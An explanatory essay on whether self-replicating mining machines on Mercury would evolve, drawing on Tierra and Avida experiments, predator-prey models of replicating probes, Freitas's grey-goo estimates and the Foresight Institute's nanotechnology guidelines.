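Three years before he first wrote about Mercury, Sandberg sketched a machine colony for regolith, the loose broken rock that covers airless worlds. Its robots were nanites, machines built on a molecular scale. Mark Crosby's *Nanodevices in regolith* (1997) quotes the first version, in which assemblers spread over the surface by moving away from one another's waste products. Other chemicals guide mining devices to an assembler or signal that a communications link is needed.

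The next day Sandberg wrote that he had come to think of the system as an ant colony. Workers dig up material and gather energy to feed "a pampered central assembler making new hives". Each worker gives off a little of a signal chemical, so the concentration rises as the colony grows. Above a certain level, the assembler switches to making nanites that build new hives, or to making parts for some large structure. Another signal stops production when the job is finished, and a damaged hive goes back to rebuilding itself first. Sandberg compared this to slime moulds, whose separate cells gather into one body when a chemical signal builds up. (On Mercury a vapour would escape into space, so the signals would have to travel through sealed tunnels or by radio.)

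Ralph Merkle, who later co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, had argued that replicators should work only in controlled surroundings and send simpler, tougher products into the world. Sandberg's hive is a compromise, with the assembler sheltered and the workers outside. A few months later, Sandberg thought it reasonable that a special environment would cost less than a robust assembler and agreed that it would also give people more control.

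The two body plans would evolve differently. An independent machine carries its own file and copies it, so selection acts on individual machines. A machine with a better drill leaves more copies, and one that helps its neighbours at its own expense leaves fewer.

Sandberg did not say where the hive would keep its instruction file. If only the central assembler holds it, a faulty worker leaves no descendants, however vigorous it is, and selection acts on whole hives. Workers could then wear themselves out for the hive, as sterile ants do. Selection would also adjust the signal threshold. A hive with a lower threshold founds new hives earlier, while it is still small, but can't equip them as well. Whether a low or high threshold does better depends on how often small hives fail.

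If every worker carries the file and can build more workers, selection also acts inside the hive. A line of workers that ignored the signal and kept multiplying would spread even as it ruined the hive, as a cancer does. The signals would also let hives steal from each other. A hive that released more of the chemical that leads miners to an assembler could attract its neighbours' miners, along with their ore.

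Selection among hives would act on fewer units. If each hive held 10,000 machines, the 850 billion machines would form only 85 million hives, and every failed design would waste a whole hive.

### The conditions for selection

Natural selection needs inheritance, variation and differences in fitness, which here means success in reproducing (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*). Whether a population of machines meets these conditions depends mostly on what happens to the file.

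Robots that copy themselves exactly produce no new variation. If an engineer landed two such designs, the one that copied itself faster would crowd out the other. This would be selection, but it would stop once only one design remained, because no third design could appear.

When a machine has a damaged body but intact files, like the one with the bent collector, its copies do not inherit the damage. Machines on rough ground may break down sooner and leave fewer copies, but a thousand generations of such losses would not change the design.

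Machines that make errors when copying their files meet all three conditions, up to a point. Ellery and Eiben give the fidelity of copying a whole genome as e^(−RL), where R is the error rate per symbol and L is the number of symbols. For a one-megabyte file, which has about 8 million bits, more than 99 per cent of copies are perfect at one error per billion bits, but only about one in 3,000 is at one error per million. Most errors that have an effect are harmful, so a lineage with the higher error rate would soon lose its design unless much of the file had no function.

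The last case is a machine that redesigns its own offspring, perhaps by testing new designs on a computer model and writing the best one into the file. Ellery's machine could not do this, because it has no general-purpose computer. A machine that could would also meet all three conditions, and its variants should be much better than random ones, since it could discard bad designs before building them. Planning does not remove selection, though, because the design program is itself in the file and may come to differ between lineages. If one version produces offspring that copy faster, that version spreads, whatever the original engineers intended.

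### A variant that copies 5 per cent faster

A small advantage in copying speed has little effect during the expansion, because the planet fills too soon. Suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds a copy in about 190 days instead of 200. If this happens at the 13th generation, when the population in the example first passes a million, the variant begins as one machine in a million. The ordinary machines triple in each generation, and the variant multiplies by about 3.17. When the planet is full 12 generations later, the variant has risen to only about two in a million.

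Most of the selection would therefore happen on the full planet. Say that vacant sites go to whichever machine has a copy ready, so that the variant wins 5 per cent more of them per head. After the whole population has replaced itself n times, the ratio of variants to ordinary machines is

V/N = 10⁻⁶ × 1.05ⁿ

The variant becomes as common as the old design after about 283 replacements, or about 2,800 years if machines last ten years. For the first 1,400 years it makes up less than one machine in a thousand, and anyone watching the planet could easily miss it. About 1,400 years after the two designs are equally common, the old one is down to one machine in a thousand. A machine that lasted 5 per cent longer would do just as well, because success on a full planet depends on how many copies a machine places in its lifetime.

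The calculation overstates how easily a new mutation spreads, because it starts with one machine in a million carrying it. On a full planet that is 850,000 machines, enough for luck to average out, whereas a new mutation begins in a single machine. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a lone mutant with a 5 per cent advantage has about a one in ten chance of founding a lasting line.

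It also assumes that copies can land anywhere. If they land a kilometre from their parents, the variant soon competes mostly with its own kind and gains ground only at the edge of its territory. By R. A. Fisher's formula for the spread of an advantageous gene, the variant would then take about 350,000 years to reach the far side of Mercury. Distant regions could evolve separately while a small improvement spread across the planet.

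### Neighbours as ore

A machine could gain a much larger advantage by taking finished parts from its neighbours. In the example, a copy made from rock takes 100 million joules per kilogram. Suppose a machine can reuse 80 per cent of another machine, using 10 million joules per kilogram to remove and refit the parts, and has to make the rest from rock. The average falls to 28 million joules per kilogram, and the copy takes 56 days instead of 200. The machine could spend up to 144 days searching for another machine to strip before mining became the better choice.

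These figures are invented, and no real ones exist. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) thinks cannibalising another replicator is probably the most energy-efficient way to make a copy, but he does not calculate the saving. The case is easier to make for scarce metals, because a machine that needs tungsten might have to process thousands of tonnes of rock to get what it could take from one neighbour.

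If a variant kept placing 3.6 times as many copies as its neighbours, it would go from one in a million to half the population in about 11 replacements, or little more than a century. The rate would fall, however, because thieves would have fewer machines to steal from as they became more common. Identical machines are the easiest to steal from, since every part of one fits every other. As designs diverge, stolen motors stop fitting and thieves have to melt more of what they take.

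A scavenger takes only dead machines, and on a full planet about 85 billion would break down every year if they lasted ten years on average. Without recycling, a thousand years of wrecks would weigh a hundred times as much as the working machines, or as much as a layer of rock 4 metres thick. They would cover the ground and keep the scarce metals out of use.

Ellery and Eiben warn that an evolving population would waste its resources in this way unless something scavenged the remains of failed variants efficiently. If variants no longer shared standard parts, scavengers would have to reduce them to metal. Sandberg suggested something similar in 1996 for spacecraft and sealed colonies, where specialised disassemblers would break waste down in stages as it moved along a pipe. On Mercury, nobody would have to assign robots to scavenge if metal were easier to get from wrecks than from rock.

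### Parasites in Tierra

The best evidence that exploitation can arise without a designer comes from software. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, in which Ray placed a single program 80 instructions long. The program finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself there and starts the copy running. When the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deletes programs that make many errors sooner. The system also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and flips other bits at random in memory.

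Tom Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, his system of self-replicating computer programs. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

A single flipped bit produced the first parasites in Tierra. Programs there find code by searching for short patterns, one of which marks the start of the copying routine. The flipped bit made that pattern match the one that marks the end of the program. The altered program therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so they found and used a neighbour's copying routine. Because they had half as much code to copy, they reproduced almost twice as fast as their hosts (Ray 1996, *parasites*).

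When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within range, so they made errors and the reaper deleted them. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again. Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and size, so the parasite made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats of 27 instructions settled between them and intercepted control as it passed from one program to another.

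Parasites also preserved variety. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host, turned mutation off, and found only eight sizes left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes, counting the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. He reports only one run of each kind, so the result is suggestive at best. A likely explanation is that the parasites did the most harm to whichever host was most common.

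The limit on copying errors also showed up. Two communities died out after their programs grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Ray suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

A Tierran parasite is much like the Mercury machine that leaves out its furnace and relies on a neighbour's. The Tierran parasite takes nothing from its neighbour by running the neighbour's code, but a furnace can't melt its owner's ore while it is melting a parasite's. Hardware parasites would therefore harm their hosts directly, and those hosts would gain more from keeping parasites out than Tierran hosts do.

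Ray also made parasitism easy by letting programs run each other's code and by having searches continue into neighbouring programs. Machines that shared equipment would be vulnerable to parasites in the same way. In an auxon colony, for instance, a variant could draw power from the electrified track without building any solar panels.

### Predators among self-replicating probes

The galaxy appears empty, although a single civilisation's self-replicating probes could have filled it long ago. One proposed answer to this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is that some probes mutate into predators and eat the rest. Forgan tested this idea by using a mathematical model to see whether the predators would wipe out their prey.

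Forgan modelled 500 stars. Ignoring travel between them, the numbers of prey (R) and predators (P) at each star follow

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

Prey multiply at rate b until they approach K, the most the star can support, and they die when they meet predators. Predators multiply only by eating prey and die at rate m. In his basic run, the two populations rose and fell for a while, then settled to steady numbers. When he let prey breed faster at some stars than at others, the total kept oscillating. Prey survived in every version, so he concluded that predators do not explain why we see no probes.

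The prey in Forgan's model survive, but the predators hold them at R = m/c. With his basic values, that is 1,000 probes per star, 95 per cent fewer than the 20,000 the star could support. This still leaves far too many probes to explain why nobody has seen one, but a reduction of that size would transform a population on Mercury. Forgan puts the predators in at the start, so his model cannot show whether they would evolve.

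Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, drop the assumption that predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits. They suppose that a probe starts eating other probes when a mutation stops it recognising the originals as its own kind. That mutation is unlikely to have also removed its ability to use raw material, so it can probably still do so, and their predators therefore multiply even without prey. In the equations, the originals decline whenever the predators exceed a certain number, and predators that can mine grow past that number whatever happens to the prey. The originals die out and the mutants replace them, until presumably a later mutant replaces them in turn.

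If a predator on Mercury can carry both a drill and cutting gear without copying much more slowly, it should replace the original machines, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. If leaving out the mining equipment lets it copy much faster, the planet could support separate miners and predators, as in Forgan's model. The prey cannot evolve defences in either model, although hosts in Tierra did.

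The prey on Mercury also could not escape predators by spreading outward forever, because the machines would meet on the far side of the planet. By contrast, Wiley (2011) argued in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that predators could never catch probes that keep spreading outward at top speed through unlimited space.

### Replicators that barely evolve

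Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, in a language he had designed for evolution. LaBar and colleagues wanted to know whether replicators that nobody had designed could evolve too. They used Avida, a later system in which short programs built from a set of 26 instructions compete for memory and processor time. They generated three billion random programs, a billion each of 8, 15 and 30 instructions, and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could too.

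They then let each of the 170 programs evolve in ten separate populations of 3,600 for 1,000 generations. Fitness more than doubled in most of them. About 3 per cent fell short of that, and LaBar and colleagues called these "evolutionary sterile". The label is a little strong, since it includes programs that improved slightly. The result shows that a program that can copy itself may have little ability to adapt. LaBar and colleagues also describe a possible extreme in which every change to a program would stop it from copying.

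A second experiment is more relevant to Mercury. The team took the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long and rewarded any that evolved the ability to perform one of nine logical operations. Each replicator evolved at least one operation in at least one of its ten populations. The standard ancestor, which Avida's designers had written by hand, performed worst, with only one of its ten populations gaining any new ability in 10,000 generations.

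A follow-up study, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015), points to the copying machinery as the reason for such differences. It found 75 replicators with the length fixed at 15 instructions. Of these, 22 copied themselves exactly when mutation was off, and 53 always miscopied themselves but still had working offspring. Nearly all fell into two classes that copied by different methods. One class was better at evolving faster copying, and the other at evolving new abilities.

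The first machine on Mercury would also be a hand-made ancestor, and its builders would surely choose a design that copied reliably. If the trade-off holds for hardware, that choice might produce a population that gets steadily better at copying and does little else. This is only a warning, because the evidence comes from a single software system, but Sandberg's plan depends heavily on the choice of ancestor.

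### Why a machine may be too brittle to evolve

Ray avoided ordinary machine code partly because almost any random change to it breaks the program. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes a related problem in earlier experiments, where programs were so fragile that they overwrote their neighbours while copying themselves, and whole populations soon died.

Tierra's language has two features meant to prevent this. It has only 32 instructions, while Ray calculated that a comparable language has about 100 billion if every number that can appear in an instruction is counted. Its programs also find where to jump by searching for patterns instead of using exact addresses, so inserting a few instructions does not send every later jump to the wrong place.

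An engineer's drawings are more like ordinary machine code. A direct encoding lists every part with its exact size and position, say a shaft 20 millimetres across and a bearing with a hole to match. If an error changes the shaft to 21 millimetres, it no longer fits and the motor does not turn. Nearly everything in Ellery's design is built around a motor, so one wrong number in the motor's description could disable the drill, the lathe and the printer together.

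Ellery and Eiben contrast direct encodings with files that describe a process of growth and tolerate mutation better. Such a file might contain a rule to make each hole slightly wider than the shaft that goes through it. A mutation that thickens the shaft then widens the hole too, so the offspring's shaft still turns.

The choice between a direct encoding and growth rules could determine whether the population evolves at all. Suppose that a better motor needs three matching changes in a direct encoding, that each occurs once in a million copies, and that any one or two of them alone are fatal. All three would occur together once in a billion billion copies, which would take about 12 million years on a full planet that places 85 billion copies a year. If one equally rare change to a growth rule had the same effect, about 85,000 new machines would have it each year.

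Some engineers would welcome brittleness as a safeguard, but anyone who wanted Sandberg's ecosystem would have to eliminate that brittleness. The file would need growth rules, and the machines would need to measure and adjust parts as they built them, so that an offspring slightly different from its parent could still work.

### From programs to hardware

The programs in Tierra and Avida copy themselves, vary and compete, so they are examples of natural selection, not just models of it. They show that one population can produce parasites, resistance and cheats without anyone planning them, and that some replicators evolve much better than others. These results should hold for any population that meets the same conditions, including populations of machines.

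Tierra doesn't show how quickly any of this would happen in hardware. As *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out, its creatures are structures of information, with instructions in place of matter, processor time in place of energy and memory in place of space. A program can write any instruction anywhere, so it never runs short of a material the way a robot could run short of tungsten. New programs overwrite dead ones, so recycling takes no extra work. A parasite can use a neighbour's copying routine without travelling to it, cutting into it or making the parts fit.

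The rewards differ too. Programs in Tierra succeed by copying themselves quickly. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) notes that those in Avida can also reproduce faster by solving problems the user sets. On Mercury, a new ability would spread only if it helped machines copy themselves or survive, unless people rewarded it.

Software also copies itself much faster. Ray's original program needed about 800 instructions to make a copy, and his laptop ran 12 million an hour, enough for about 15,000 copies. The 10,000 generations of the second Avida experiment would take machines on Mercury 11,000 years at 400 days each, and ten times as long if machines had to wait ten years for a site. But Mercury would hold far more machines. A change that occurs once in a billion copies would probably never have appeared in one of those Avida populations, which made about 100 million copies in all. On a full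 planet, it would appear about 850 times whenever the population replaced itself.

Researchers have learned little about any of this from physical replicators so far. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives two early examples, Penrose's chains of wooden blocks and Jacobson's trains on a model railway. Both assemble copies from pieces people have already made. To measure how often a slightly altered machine still works, researchers would need a machine that makes its own parts from a file. They could then change the file one entry at a time and count the offspring that run.

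## The argument for forbidding replicators to evolve

Most people who want to forbid replicators to evolve have worked on molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical construction of things molecule by molecule. They worried about microscopic machines getting loose on Earth, rather than 10-tonne miners on airless worlds. The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known warning in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagined artificial plants that crowd out real ones, and tough artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnologists came to call this scenario "grey goo".

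Their objections to evolution lie scattered across several documents. Put together and filled out a little, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Machines will pass some copying errors on to their offspring.
2. Selection favours whatever copies itself best, whatever the designer wanted. Useful work and safety limits are costs, so variants shed them.
3. Some variants could harm people, other machines or living things.
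4. Nobody can recall a population once it has spread.
5. People can get what evolution offers more safely by designing machines, or by evolving the designs in simulation.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should oppose letting replicators evolve in the open. But Drexler and the others were arguing about Earth, and some of the premises are much weaker on Mercury.

### Whether machines will pass on their errors

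Protecting the instruction file from copying errors would remove one source of variation for selection to act on, but Freitas and Merkle warn that even a perfect file may not be enough to stop evolution. They quote Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, who pointed out that a faulty robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same fault, even from an unchanged blueprint. Engineers who checked only the file would miss such faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change to DNA.

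Few faults probably persist through the body, though, because each machine would have to pass the fault on at full strength. If each new arm had only half its parent's error, the error would shrink about a thousandfold in ten generations. Errors in the file don't fade like this, so they matter more.

Drexler doubted that even those would lead to evolution. He thought that someone could build a replicator that couldn't evolve, and that evolvability would be "a distinct and challenging goal", as Freitas and Merkle report. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reprints his summary of a paper he later wrote on the subject. To evolve, a system must regularly tolerate significant, uncoordinated changes and still work and compete after each one. Organisms have to meet this condition, which has shaped how they develop and how their parts fit together. Machines don't have to meet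 it, and most don't. An engineer can change many parts at once and pass through intermediate designs that would never run.

Two readers of that post objected. One noted that a computer often keeps working with bad patches on its disk or a failed internal cable. The other said the post applied a double standard, counting an organism as tolerant if it survives and reproduces at all, but a machine as broken if it is less than perfect. These objections are especially strong on Mercury, where a machine that stopped at every worn bearing would not last long. Its builders would therefore give it spare capacity and ways to adjust itself, which would also let its offspring keep running with a part built from an incorrect description.

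The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a comment from the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, raises a different objection. Evolution takes place in the file, so a rigid body need not prevent it. If the file is highly compressed, changing one bit could widen a pipe together with its fittings, valves and supports. This would work only if the compression took the form of growth rules, because a random change to an ordinary compressed file usually produces garbage. But a machine with Ellery's magnetic memory would have to make and thread a ring for every bit, so its designer would have a good reason to replace a long parts list with a few short rules, and might unintentionally make the machine able to evolve.

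Freitas and Merkle would leave out several other features for the same reason. In 1989 Merkle advised against letting artificial replicators exchange genetic material, as in sex, because this contributes so much to evolution in nature. They also want to avoid files that can grow longer, machines that learn from their surroundings, and transfers of instructions between different kinds of machine. They advise against dividing the environment into separate regions, too, which would be hard to avoid on Mercury because the planet already has sunlit polar ridges, permanently dark craters and scorching plains.

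These points matter to an engineer who wants exact copies, but Sandberg's machines would satisfy the first premise by design. If Drexler is right about brittleness, few other machines would satisfy it, and a ban on evolution would mostly have to stop people from deliberately building machines that can evolve.

### What selection would strip out

Selection removes useful work, as in the case of the shell builders' metal launcher. It is likely to remove safety limits even faster, because many of them exist to reduce copying.

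One common proposal is a termination date, after which a machine shuts itself down. Suppose this cuts the average machine's life on a full Mercury from ten years to five. A variant that ignores the date takes as many vacant sites per machine but dies half as often. The ratio of variants to ordinary machines then grows by about a tenth every year. A variant that starts at one in a million therefore becomes as common as the ordinary machines after about 140 years, compared with 2,800 years for the variant that copied 5 per cent faster.

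Freitas and Merkle stress that humanity has lived with self-replicating things, from horses to bacteria, for thousands of years and relies on them for foods such as beer. They expect people to go on managing the risks. But farmers keep cows docile and productive by choosing which ones breed. A reader of the space blog Centauri Dreams, discussing self-replicating probes, argued that a tame species either returns to the wild or dies out unless people keep selecting it. Selecting machines this way would mean inspecting them as a farmer inspects a herd, and nobody could inspect 850 billion machines.

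Half of this premise doesn't apply to Sandberg's machines, because they have no assigned job. The other half, the loss of safety limits, is a problem for him only if machines without those limits would do harm.

### Freitas's calculation for Earth

The most careful study of that harm is Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Ecophagy means eating an ecosystem. Freitas asked how fast microscopic machines built mostly of carbon could convert all life on Earth into copies of themselves, and whether anyone would notice in time. Living matter is an unusually good target because it supplies both carbon and fuel.

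He estimated that the smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. If only copying time limited growth, one such machine and its descendants could use up the biosphere in about two hours.

Waste heat makes this impossible. Freitas took Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery releases about 100 million joules, and he put the total mass of living things at about 5 trillion tonnes. Releasing that much heat over 20 months would be like adding 5% to the sunlight reaching Earth. The surface would warm by about 4 °C, roughly the change he thought climate scientists would detect at once. Faster machines would produce more warming. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days, and the living things they were consuming would boil.

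The heat would also slow them down early. In one of his examples, the machines reach the temperature limit when they amount to only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

The figure of 20 months is uncertain because it depends on Freitas's assumptions about energy use. He assumes that every kilogram of living matter takes 100 million joules to convert, although he expects at most 23 per cent of it to become machines. If only the finished machines count, the job could be done in under five months with the same warming. The estimate of energy per kilogram matters even more. Drexler thought that 0.1 million joules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would cut the time to about 14 hours, but Freitas knew of no design that could come close.

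He concluded that in every scenario he examined, watchful authorities could detect the machines early enough to respond. He also thought machines able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise purely by accident. Creating them would take long, purposeful effort, or deliberate experiments in creating general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with evolutionary methods. Sandberg proposes an experiment of that sort on another planet.

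### What carries over to machines that eat rock

Mercury has nothing for such machines to consume except rock, which contains very little usable energy. For the same reason, Freitas did not regard the conversion of Earth's crust as a primary concern. Natural radioactivity and underground heat are far too weak to run the machines, and sunlight doesn't reach below the surface. Machines that consume rock can therefore grow only as fast as sunlight allows.

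He did work out one case of this, "grey lichens", which are tiny solar-powered machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen. If they covered all of Earth's land and used 30 per cent of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of the ground.

The same reasoning gives a faster result on Mercury. The planet is much smaller than Earth but so close to the Sun that it receives nearly the same total sunlight, with no sea or cloud in the way. Covering it with panels that are 20 per cent efficient could provide enough power to build the same mass in under six months. Scarce elements would also limit machines less in some cases. Several designs Freitas examined need so much sulphur that a shortage on Earth could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, compared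 with at most about two in Mercury's most sulphur-rich ground.

Waste heat would not reveal spreading replicators on an airless world as it would on Earth. Machines that burn living matter warm the planet by releasing energy that plants had stored, whereas solar-powered machines release energy that the ground would mostly have absorbed anyway. Freitas proposed constant soil sampling to detect grey lichens. A satellite could easily photograph 10-tonne machines on Mercury, but microscopic ones could spread far before anyone saw them.

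The possible victims are different too. A variant that strips its neighbours for tungsten would just as readily strip a visiting rover or the life-support plant of a human outpost. Machines could also cover the best landing sites and use up the polar ice. These losses and the danger to visitors would be serious, but much less so than the end of life on Earth. Unless a variant could leave the planet, this premise is a good reason to stay away from the machines but a much weaker reason to forbid them.

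### Runaway growth and evolution

Every machine in Freitas's grey goo calculation is an exact copy of the first. The disaster comes entirely from how many there are, so a ban on evolution would not prevent it.

Exact copies do have a weakness. In a mailing-list thread in April 1999, a contributor named Emlyn asked how long bacteria or insects would take to evolve a way to feed on the goo, or to outcompete machines that could not adapt. Such evolution might save the biosphere if the machines spread over many decades, but it would be little help if they finished in a couple of years. Mercury has no life that could evolve to resist them.

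Evolution can also happen without runaway growth. If a thousand machines in a sealed hall all depended on a metal that people delivered in fixed amounts, their designs could change beyond recognition while their number stayed constant. The same could happen on Mercury once it was full of machines and new ones only replaced dead ones. The danger in such a population is that people would understand the machines less and less.

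The worst case combines rapid growth with evolution, because evolution can remove the limits on growth. The machines in the hall remain few until a variant appears that can replicate without the delivered metal. Rapid growth then makes further changes more likely, because a rare copying error is far more likely to occur among billions of machines than among a thousand. A limit on numbers is therefore only as reliable as the design's resistance to evolution. Banning evolution is not enough either, since exact copies could still overrun a planet.

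### A threat, or another ecology

Participants in the same 1999 thread disagreed sharply over whether a world of evolving machines would be a catastrophe. Lyle Burkhead started the dispute by calling the image of goo eating everything in its path "fantastic". He argued that any free-living replicator would be a kind of life, which he called "hard life", and would face the usual limits of time, space and energy. Hard life would come in all sizes, "from microbes to Godzilla", and every species would have its own niche, predators and parasites.

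A day later, Burkhead predicted "an entire ecology of mechanical replicators" that would eat one another, reproduce and evolve. He wrote that if there were predatory submarines, other submarines would keep their numbers down. He still expected hard life to have the advantage over natural life.

Eugene Leitl replied that a military replicator is a weapon. He allowed that releasing one might eventually produce beautiful new ecosystems, though even that was uncertain. He added, "But even if, we won't be there to see it." He thought the stakes were far too high to accept even a small doubt.

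Replying to Yudkowsky the same day, Burkhead said that humans and rabbits in their present form would probably disappear eventually anyway. He expected the change to be slow by human standards and did not think it worth worrying about. He wrote that bacteria stop at the edge of the dish, and that any new form of life would also run into limits.

Leitl and Burkhead largely agree on what a machine ecology would be like. They disagree about how fast it would arrive and whether it would matter if it replaced us. On Earth, Leitl's argument is much stronger. Burkhead's predators might keep the ecology in balance by limiting each kind of machine, as Forgan's did, but the machines as a whole could still displace everything that had lived there before, including people.

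Leitl's objection depends on replicators displacing someone, and nobody lives on Mercury. Without that objection, his reply leaves only his concession that something beautiful might grow.

### Whether anyone could call the machines back

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that self-reproducing probes would endanger their makers and anyone else the probes met. According to Centauri Dreams, they thought any civilisation able to build such probes would realise this and refrain. A reader of the blog added that if a mechanical species escaped its makers' control among the stars, nobody could reverse the mistake, so the makers would have to be completely certain that they could prevent evolution permanently.

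A recall would be hard at the growth rates in the Mercury example. If people destroyed all but one in a million of the machines on a full planet, about 850,000 would survive, and with so much empty ground they could return to their old numbers in about 14 years.

Freitas is more optimistic, at least about early action, because defenders can prepare in advance, they don't need to put effort into copying themselves, and wrecking a complicated machine takes less work than building one. By his rule, to hold a population of replicators steady, the defenders' total mass must equal that of the replicators, multiplied by the time it takes to destroy one and divided by the time one takes to copy itself.

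Suppose a hunter on Mercury weighed as much as a miner and needed a day to find and disable each one. Because each miner takes 200 days to make a copy, one hunter could keep 200 miners from increasing in number. After 13 generations, 8,000 hunters would be enough, but a full planet would require more than 4 billion. Nobody could supply that many without letting the hunters copy themselves, which would only add a new predator to the ecosystem. The computer scientist Bill Joy had a similar fear about Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle, he called a nanotechnological shield against ecophagy so "outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

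Evolution makes a recall harder in a way that growth alone does not. Exact copies share every weakness, so a method that disables one should disable them all. In a population that varies, a partial recall selects for the machines that are hardest to find or switch off. Their offspring inherit the traits that saved them, so a second attempt with the same method would do worse than the first. Of the five premises, this one is weakened least when the argument is applied to Mercury, and it gives Sandberg's critics a reason to object to evolution in particular.

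### Design as a substitute for evolution

Freitas agrees with Merkle that replicators should stay in controlled surroundings and make products for use outside, so neither sees a need to release them. Their main example is a medical device that works inside a patient. It does not need to copy itself there, and without the copying equipment it can be smaller, simpler and better at its job.

Drexler came to a similar position. In 2004 he and Phoenix published *Safe exponential manufacturing*, whose abstract is reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Drexler now thought the early emphasis on self-replication, which came from taking biology as the model, was unnecessary because tiny tools fixed inside a desktop factory could do the manufacturing. Once removed, a tool would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Since industry had no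 use for free-living replicators, he and Phoenix wanted to prohibit anything that resembled a dangerous one. They worried more about weapons.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, went further and claimed that molecular manufacturing carries no risk at all of producing grey goo by accident. It lists five abilities that a runaway machine would have to combine:

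- moving about
- keeping out harmful chemicals and radiation
- carrying its own complete blueprints, with a computer to read them
- breaking down raw materials
- building parts

A tool in a desktop factory can do only the last of these. The reassurance is convincing for factories, but it doesn't apply on Mercury, where a machine that lives off local resources would need all five from the start.

Freitas and Merkle expect that evolvable hardware would probably gain new abilities faster than "centrally-planned machinery", but they treat this as a temptation to resist and would rather have people design the machines. Anyone who still wants evolution's inventions could evolve designs on a computer instead. The moratorium that Freitas proposed on experiments with replicating hardware would allow this, since it exempts software simulations.

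Freitas and Merkle, however, give a reason to be wary of building machines from designs evolved on a computer. Evolutionary methods improve a design through many small changes, each of which has to work, and copying errors produce the same kind of changes. A machine built from an evolved design might therefore be unusually good at evolving further, while a hand-designed machine would be more likely to break when miscopied. The designer could avoid this by rewriting the finished design as a rigid list of parts, but the file would be much longer.

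The fifth premise looks sound for a manufacturer, but it doesn't address Sandberg's aim. He wanted the evolving ecosystem for itself, which no designed substitute could provide.

### From the argument to rules

People who accepted the argument also tried to turn it into rules. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, with Freitas and Merkle among the many contributors, drew up guidelines for molecular nanotechnology that loosely resemble the earlier American rules on recombinant DNA. Under these guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Any information that machines copy should be free of errors. Designs should limit replicators' spread and make them traceable, and mutation should take place only in sealed laboratories.

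The guidelines only "discourage" evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system, but they absolutely forbid copying in the wild. These priorities make sense if the main fear is grey goo, which needs no evolution. If the ban on copying applied to Sandberg's machines, it would exclude them even if they never evolved. Zyvex, the nanotechnology company where Freitas and Merkle worked, became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000, the same month that Sandberg first proposed his ecology for Mercury.

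The guidelines were voluntary. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of nanotechnology's safety, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature, but the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

Freitas and Merkle opposed a ban on the whole technology because they expected it to fail and leave responsible countries defenceless against people who ignored it. They preferred to outlaw only the most dangerous machines, but that requires a test for danger, and self-replication may be a poor one. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two desktop factories. One turns simple chemicals such as acetylene into tiny standard blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The other only assembles blocks that somebody else supplies. The assembler could easily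 copy itself, while the full factory would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery to do so. Yet the full factory would be far more useful to a government that wanted the whole technology.

Closure would be a better test of accident risk. The block assembler stops when its blocks run out, however well it copies itself, but a machine with full closure stops only when it has used up the planet's usable material. By that measure, a finished Mercury replicator is about as dangerous as a machine can be, and it is tolerable only because Mercury has so little to damage.

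Freeman Dyson thought that the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them with experience, as they had relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. Biologists gained that experience by working with altered organisms in laboratories. The Foresight guidelines would let people learn from machines in a similar way, but Freitas's moratorium covers every experiment with foraging replicators in hardware, so under it people could gain experience only from software.

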